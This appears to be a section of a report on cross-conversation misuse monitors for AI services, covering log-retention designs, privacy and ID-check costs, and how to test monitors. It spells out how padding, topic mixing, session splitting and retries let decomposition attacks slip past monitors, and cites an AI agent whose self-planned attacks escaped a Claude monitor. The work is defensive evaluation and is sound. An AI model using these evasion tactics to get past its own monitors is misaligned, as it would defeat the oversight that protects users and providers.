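In August and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced designs that retain records of past use without giving their staff access to the text. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can store the logs in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's reviewers. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing also analyses related interactions together, in storage that the customer controls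 or that only the customer's keys can decrypt. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement.

Anthropic's system was due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. Until they receive it, eligible customers can use the Fable models in their internal applications with zero retention. Real-time classifiers still apply, but Anthropic has no stored text it could use to connect these customers' sessions.

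Both designs are well suited to stolen credentials, because the account's owner wants to know about the theft. They are less suited to cases where the customer is the attacker, because an alert reveals what the monitor has detected. OpenAI's design reduces this problem by also informing the provider. Separate stores may also make it harder to compare different customers' requests. An attacker with stolen keys from four companies could leave one suspicious turn in each store, and each total would stop at 0.5.

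### Costs to honest users, and possible replies

Retaining conversations is a form of surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic replies that, by default, its staff cannot read business customers' retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open them, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These rules limit who can read the data but not how much the company stores.

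False alarms make the problem worse because they extend the retention period. If a service with Corll's error rates and one attack in every 10,000 conversations kept everything it flagged for two years, more than 99% of the archived conversations would be harmless. A second, stricter check before long-term storage would remove most of the harmless ones.

Identity checks create another collection of sensitive data. Kim, in *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, reports that privacy advocates object to AI platforms gathering identity data from millions of users as a condition of access. In April 2026 the governor of Wisconsin vetoed an age-verification bill over similar concerns about ID documents and biometric data. Anthropic leaves the images from its identity checks with Persona, a verification contractor. Anthropic can view them there, for instance during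 an appeal, but says it doesn't copy or store them. This keeps the images separate from the chats, but Persona's collection could still leak.

Document checks also exclude people who lack accepted ID. Anthropic rejects digital IDs and temporary paper documents, which may be all that a refugee or someone with a stolen passport has. OpenAI requires an ID from a supported country or territory. Providers can reduce the harm by asking for documents only when someone wants a sensitive capability, which keeps ordinary use open. They could also let universities or employers vouch for people without documents. Douceur's result on vouching applies to this too, so the service should limit how many people each institution can vouch for and review its right to vouch if accounts it vouched for are used in attacks.

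Law limits retention as well. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires a lawful basis for processing personal data and forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. A provider therefore has to justify how long it keeps text, and one whose monitor uses scores that fade within a month has little reason to keep text for a year. Willing writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR and that this kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting Anthropic's models. That is too broad, because the GDPR covers only personal data and has no general ban on keeping them for 30 days. Customers may also have promised their own clients stricter terms than the law requires.

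One way to store less is to keep scores and delete the text. A record with an account code, a date and a score is enough for a running sum, a top-k rule or a count of hits. But then a judge can't reread the suspicious turns, an improved scorer can't reassess them, and a user who appeals against a block has no text to point to unless they kept a copy.

A short summary preserves more of the meaning. The service could record which sensitive capability each answer supplied, without the question or the user's explanation. This helps the monitor detect a decomposition attack, because it can check whether the recorded pieces fit together. The summary is still personal data if the service can link it to a person, and a list of the sensitive subjects someone has asked about may reveal more than many complete conversations. Mistakes also last longer, because if the summariser labels a nurse's question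 about overdoses as a request for poisoning advice, no later reviewer can see the original wording and correct the label.

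## Testing a monitor against padding, mixing and fresh starts

Each design discussed so far resists some evasion tactics and fails against others, so a recall figure means little without a list of the tactics tested. A test also has to measure how the monitor treats honest users who ramble, change the subject or open new chats. The tester has to choose the unit over which harm scores accumulate and the threshold before running any attack.

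### Fixing the unit and the threshold

The form of a test case depends on the unit over which the monitor accumulates harm scores. Testing a monitor that scores conversations requires complete conversations. Testing one that scores accounts requires account histories of realistic length, because false alarms build up over time, and testing one that clusters all traffic requires a realistic volume of requests from unrelated users. Sun and colleagues recommend that an evaluation also explain why the chosen unit should match the people who share answers, and describe what the monitor does after a block.

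The tester then picks an acceptable false positive rate for the service and finds the threshold that produces it on harmless traffic used for nothing else in the test. This takes a lot of data. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 300 harmless conversations could still have a false positive rate of about 1%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations with no false alarms. Pramod and colleagues used 58 harmless transcripts to fix thresholds in advance for decomposition attacks, aiming for a 10% rate. On the remaining harmless transcripts, the actual rates ranged from 1.3% to 13.0%, depending on the design and model.

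The held-out traffic should include subjects the builder did not use for tuning. Sun and colleagues tested a running-summary monitor that stayed within its 1% limit for denying matched controls in the main test, but denied 64.73% of matched controls from eleven unfamiliar task families. They reported the overrun and kept the threshold. Adjusting it after seeing the results would have hidden the problem a live service would face.

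Real chat logs are a good source of ordinary traffic, but they also contain misuse. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes automatic detectors for abusive and manipulative messages to chatbots. One combination of detectors flagged 3.00% of user turns. After correcting for detector errors, the paper estimates that 0.90% of all user turns were genuine cases. The logs came from a site that attracts many jailbreak attempts, so other services may have fewer. Because such logs contain some misuse, some of a monitor's apparent false alarms on them are correct. Deleting every flagged conversation would also remove the conversations with novelists and nurses that the test most needs, so it is better to have people review a sample of the flagged ones.

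### Varying one tactic at a time, then combining them

The table lists suggested settings for a first round of tests. The tester changes one row at a time and leaves the others at their lowest setting.

| What to vary | Possible settings | What a fall in recall points to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless turns per suspicious turn | 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 | An aggregation rule that forgets or averages |
| Position of the harmless turns | Before or between the suspicious ones | Averages and shares (before), windows and fading sums (between) |
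| Number of unrelated topics | 0, 1, 3 | A scorer or judge that loses track of the purpose |
| Sessions or accounts | 1, 2, 4, one per suspicious turn | A unit of accumulation that is too small |
| Attempts per request | 1, 2, 5 | Blocks that depend on wording |

Mixing topics also adds turns, so the tester has to separate its effect from that of padding. The tester can add the same number of harmless turns to two versions of a conversation, staying on the subject of the task in one and switching to unrelated subjects in the other. If only the second version lowers recall, the topic change is responsible. The light mixing in the Oxford benchmark lowered monitors' recall by only a few points, so a test should also include heavier mixing and topics chosen to make the task look innocent.

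Testing the tactics together can reveal failures that separate tests miss. Suppose the decaying sum has a factor of 0.9 and an alarm at 0.7, and the attacker sends the four suspicious turns of the running example. With eight harmless turns between consecutive suspicious turns, the total peaks at 0.50, 0.69 and then 0.77, so the alarm sounds at the third suspicious turn. If the attacker splits the four turns evenly between two sessions without padding, each session reaches 0.95 and triggers the alarm. If the attacker does both, each session peaks at 0.69, so moderate amounts of padding and splitting together evade a monitor that catches each alone.

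The tester also has to confirm that an altered attack still works. Pramod and colleagues had a language model rewrite transcripts that their monitors had caught. When the model could rewrite a whole transcript freely, 30% to 60% of the results were no longer harmful. Counting those as successful evasions would make a monitor look worse than it is. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by running the code in each answer and checking that the pieces fitted together.

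Fixed settings represent an attacker who never changes plan. A second round should let the attacker see which requests the service blocks and adjust the padding, wording and sessions accordingly. Rewriting stored transcripts is a weak substitute. In the Oxford experiment, the rewriting model could not change what the agent had already done. It had up to five attempts and learned why each had failed. Against the monitor that judges the latest action, at its 10% threshold, it succeeded with none of 40 prompt-injection transcripts and one of 40 decomposition transcripts.

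Pramod and colleagues contrast this with work by Najt and colleagues (2026), in which 20 of 40 purpose-built attacks escaped a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor in all ten trials at a 1% false positive rate. The adversary there was the AI agent itself, which could plan its actions to fit a cover story. A person misusing a chat service has less control than that agent, but more than someone who can only edit a finished transcript.

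### Giving harmless users the same padding and mixing

If only the attacks contain padding and topic changes, a monitor can score well by treating length or topic changes as suspicious. It would then flag anyone who plans a holiday and debugs a spreadsheet in the same chat. The tester should therefore add the same number of turns, topics and sessions to the harmless conversations. The tester should also measure the false positive rate on these altered conversations too, using the same threshold.

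The test also needs matched controls, which are harmless requests for the same capabilities that attackers want. Without them, a monitor that refuses everyone who asks for those capabilities would get perfect results. The test would then measure how well the monitor recognises sensitive subjects and wouldn't show how it treats honest security engineers. For a cumulative monitor, the controls should match whole conversations as well as single requests. A good control for a four-step phishing task might be an IT department's staff training exercise that needs the same four pieces.

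Good controls are hard to make. Mishra and colleagues paired each attack with a harmless conversation on the same topic and with the same number of turns, so a monitor could not use length to tell them apart. One kind of attack gathers harmless-looking facts about a person until together they violate that person's privacy. The harmless versions asked about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the attacks targeted fictional people. The monitor's signal for this kind of attack counts names and places, and it could score the harmless versions higher than the attacks.

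An easy safeguard is to check whether a simple classifier can separate attacks from controls using information that should be useless, such as the number of turns, the length of the text or its first hundred characters. If it succeeds with any of these, the tester should repair the data before testing the monitor.

### Counting false alarms per request, per conversation and per user

Suppose 1,000 honest users send 500 requests each and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, or 500. If the errors are random, about 39% of users get at least one false alarm. If they all fall on ten novelists, only 1% of users get any, but each of those ten gets 50. The error rate per request is the same in both cases, but random errors need a higher threshold or a second check, while concentrated errors need a better scorer for the affected group.

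The rate per request determines how many answers the service withholds, and the rate per conversation determines how often someone's work gets interrupted. The rate per user is the best guide to how many customers the monitor will annoy or drive away. The per-user rate needs a time period, because almost any monitor will eventually flag a user who stays for years. The report should also give the rate for the worst-affected group.

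In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, at least one detector flagged 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations. Of the flagged turns, 37.4% repeated an earlier flagged turn word for word. The jailbreak detector raised 6,403 flags on only 2,199 distinct texts. Counting every flag as a separate case would give a few popular templates far too much weight, so a test report should also count distinct texts.

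Repetition can also make results look more certain than they are. One test by Sun and colleagues contained 1,275,392 matched-control events, produced by replaying 2,491 requests 512 times each. The researchers based their margins of error on 19 groups of related tasks, not on the individual events. A builder who replays the same conversations with different padding should likewise count 30 padded versions of one attack as a single attack when calculating margins of error.

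A test should also state the unit it uses to measure recall. A blocked attacker can try again, so the test should report both the share of campaigns with at least one block and the share in which the attacker never completes the task.

### How early the flag comes

A monitor that recognises an attack after the agent has sent the stolen data has caught it too late. Pramod and colleagues therefore defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. A detection counts only if the monitor's first flag falls inside this window.

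In the phishing example described earlier, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email to staff, and closes at message 68, when it mails the stolen data to the attacker. A first flag at message 14, when the agent drafts the email, is too early because a draft harms nobody. A first flag at message 71 is too late. The median window for decomposition attacks is 10 messages, so this one is unusually long.

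Most of the designs with a usable threshold caught 78% to 96% of the harmful decomposition transcripts, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of them. The table shows four designs on Gemma 4. The first three columns of figures use a threshold fixed in advance, and the last uses the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data.

| Design | Caught | First flag too early | First flag in window | In window, threshold chosen on test data |
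|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the current message | 78% | 44% | 33% | 33% |
| Full history, judges all tasks together | 94% | 89% | 4% | 17% |
| Full history, judges the latest action | 96% | 74% | 21% | 43% |
| Extracts quotes, then judges them | 92% | 52% | 38% | 50% |

Late flags were rare, so nearly all the lost credit came from early ones. But an early flag isn't necessarily a mistake. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that 18 were on preparatory steps, such as drafting the phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was a few steps late, and one had no harmful content behind it.

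Part of the gap also comes from the scoring rule. The window always opens on a message from the agent, but the monitor that judges all tasks together often flagged the user's request just before it. When the researchers counted only flags on the agent's messages, this monitor's best score rose from 17% to 41%. The labels are also uncertain. A language model marked where each window opens, and a model from another company chose exactly the same message in 27 of 40 transcripts.

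A test report should therefore give the shares of early, timely, late and missing flags separately. An early flag on preparation may be very useful to a service that responds by watching the user more closely, but it is weak grounds for banning someone who has so far only drafted an email.

Padding distorts several common measures of timing. *TRACER* (2026), which predicts when an automated service dialogue will fail, scores earliness as the share of the dialogue that remains when the alarm sounds. By this measure, an alarm at turn 10 of a 20-turn attack scores 0.5. If the attacker adds 20 harmless turns at the end, the same alarm scores 0.75, although it came no earlier. Padding between harmful steps also lengthens the harm window, so a flag can earn credit on more messages.

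Counting the harmful steps completed before detection avoids this problem. Brown and colleagues use such a count, and when the monitor misses a campaign, they record the full length of the attack. *TRACER* also reports the average turn of detection, but only for the failures it detects. That average could favour a monitor that catches only one of ten attacks, an easy one, at turn 2 over a monitor that catches all ten at turn 4 on average, so it should appear only alongside recall.

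### How tests mislead

Flaws in the test data can make a scorer look better than it is. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, every matched control began with the same 162 characters, left over from how the researchers generated the controls, and none of the original attack requests did. A simple word-based scorer separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.9999. When the researchers deleted the shared introduction, including these characters, the AUC fell to 0.4889, slightly worse than guessing.

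The language-model monitors could read only 400 characters, so for 2,488 of the 2,491 controls in the test, the excerpt ended before the request began. A tester should therefore log what the monitor receives after any truncation, especially in padding tests, where the added text may push the evidence out of the input. The monitor's recall would then fall because of the input limit, and a better aggregation rule would not help.

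Choosing a monitor's threshold on the test data can also make its timing look better than it is. Over 500 random splits of the harmless Oxford transcripts, doing so raised the share of timely flags on Gemma 4 by about 0.12 on average, compared with fixing the threshold beforehand, while recall barely changed. Timing can improve this way because a stricter threshold can delay a first flag until it falls inside the window. The monitor that judges the latest action beat the one that reads only the current message when thresholds were chosen on the test data, but lost to it when they were fixed beforehand.

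Software faults can make a good monitor look useless. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 began each answer with long reasoning that used up its output allowance before it reached a score, and the test software recorded every missing score as the lowest possible one. One monitor's AUC was 0.500 with this fault and 0.967 without it. Pramod and colleagues suggest checking for such faults by counting the different scores a monitor produces, which requires no labels. Here, the fault had reduced the count from 303 to 10.

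The same check helps interpret a result from Sun and colleagues. After they removed the shared introduction, one of their monitors had an AUC of 0.5018, but it had given 2,529 of 2,533 requests the same score. This is a reason to inspect the monitor's settings before drawing conclusions about its design.

Even the smallest test should include retries, because a defence that stops single attempts can still fail when the attacker rewords a blocked request. In the easier experiment by Sun and colleagues, two defences held up well against single attempts but stopped almost nothing after one retry.

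### When one conversation in 10,000 is harmful

Attacks are much rarer in live traffic than in tests, so most alarms are false, as the figures for Corll's monitor showed. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor has a recall of 66% and a false positive rate of 1.5%, roughly what Brown and colleagues measured with 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. In a million conversations, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 66 of them. It also flags 1.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 15,000:

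false alarms per true alarm = (0.015 × 999,900) / (0.66 × 100) ≈ 227

Fewer than one alarm in 200 is correct. With one attack in every 100 conversations, the same monitor would raise only about two false alarms for each correct one. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score because it depends on how common attacks are, and the people who build a benchmark choose that rate.

The figure of 227 may be too low. Brown and colleagues measured recall per campaign and false positives per conversation, but the calculation treats each harmful conversation as a separate campaign. If each campaign covers five conversations, the 100 harmful conversations make up 20 campaigns. The monitor would then catch about 13 campaigns, with more than 1,100 false alarms for each one caught.

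Automatically blocking conversations that trigger these alarms would interrupt 15,000 harmless conversations to stop 66 attacks, and would miss another 34. This is reasonable only if stopping one attack justifies wrongly blocking about 227 conversations. Preventing help with a weapon that could kill thousands might justify that, but preventing help with a phishing email is unlikely to. The monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.007% to raise only one false alarm per true alarm at the same recall.

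Having people review every alarm also takes a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, reviewing 15,000 conversations takes about 2,500 hours. A service can instead set its flag rate by how many conversations its reviewers can read. If it handles a million conversations a day and its reviewers can read 500, it can flag at most 0.05% of conversations, and the tester should report recall at that rate.

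A milder response is to delay the next answer for a few seconds while a stronger monitor reads the history. An honest user may barely notice. Suppose this second monitor confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. About 59 attacks and 300 harmless conversations would then remain from the original million, or about five false alarms for each true one. People could review these in about 60 hours. The 2% rate has to be measured on harmless conversations that the first monitor flagged, because novelists, nurses and security engineers write a far larger share of those than of ordinary traffic.

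Human review often takes too long to prevent harm, since nobody can recall data an agent has already sent. A service can hold only the agent's actions that are hard to undo, such as sending messages, making payments or deleting files, and let the rest of the work continue. If a monitor flags a phishing email while it is still a draft, the service can put the conversation on a watch list and hold the email when the agent tries to send it.

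Blocking is easier to justify where attacks are more common. If one in 100 requests for a rarely needed capability is part of an attack, a monitor with the same error rates raises about two false alarms for each true one. But the false positive rate for those requests has to be measured on matched controls, and it may be much higher than 1.5%. At 20%, the monitor would raise 30 false alarms for each true one.
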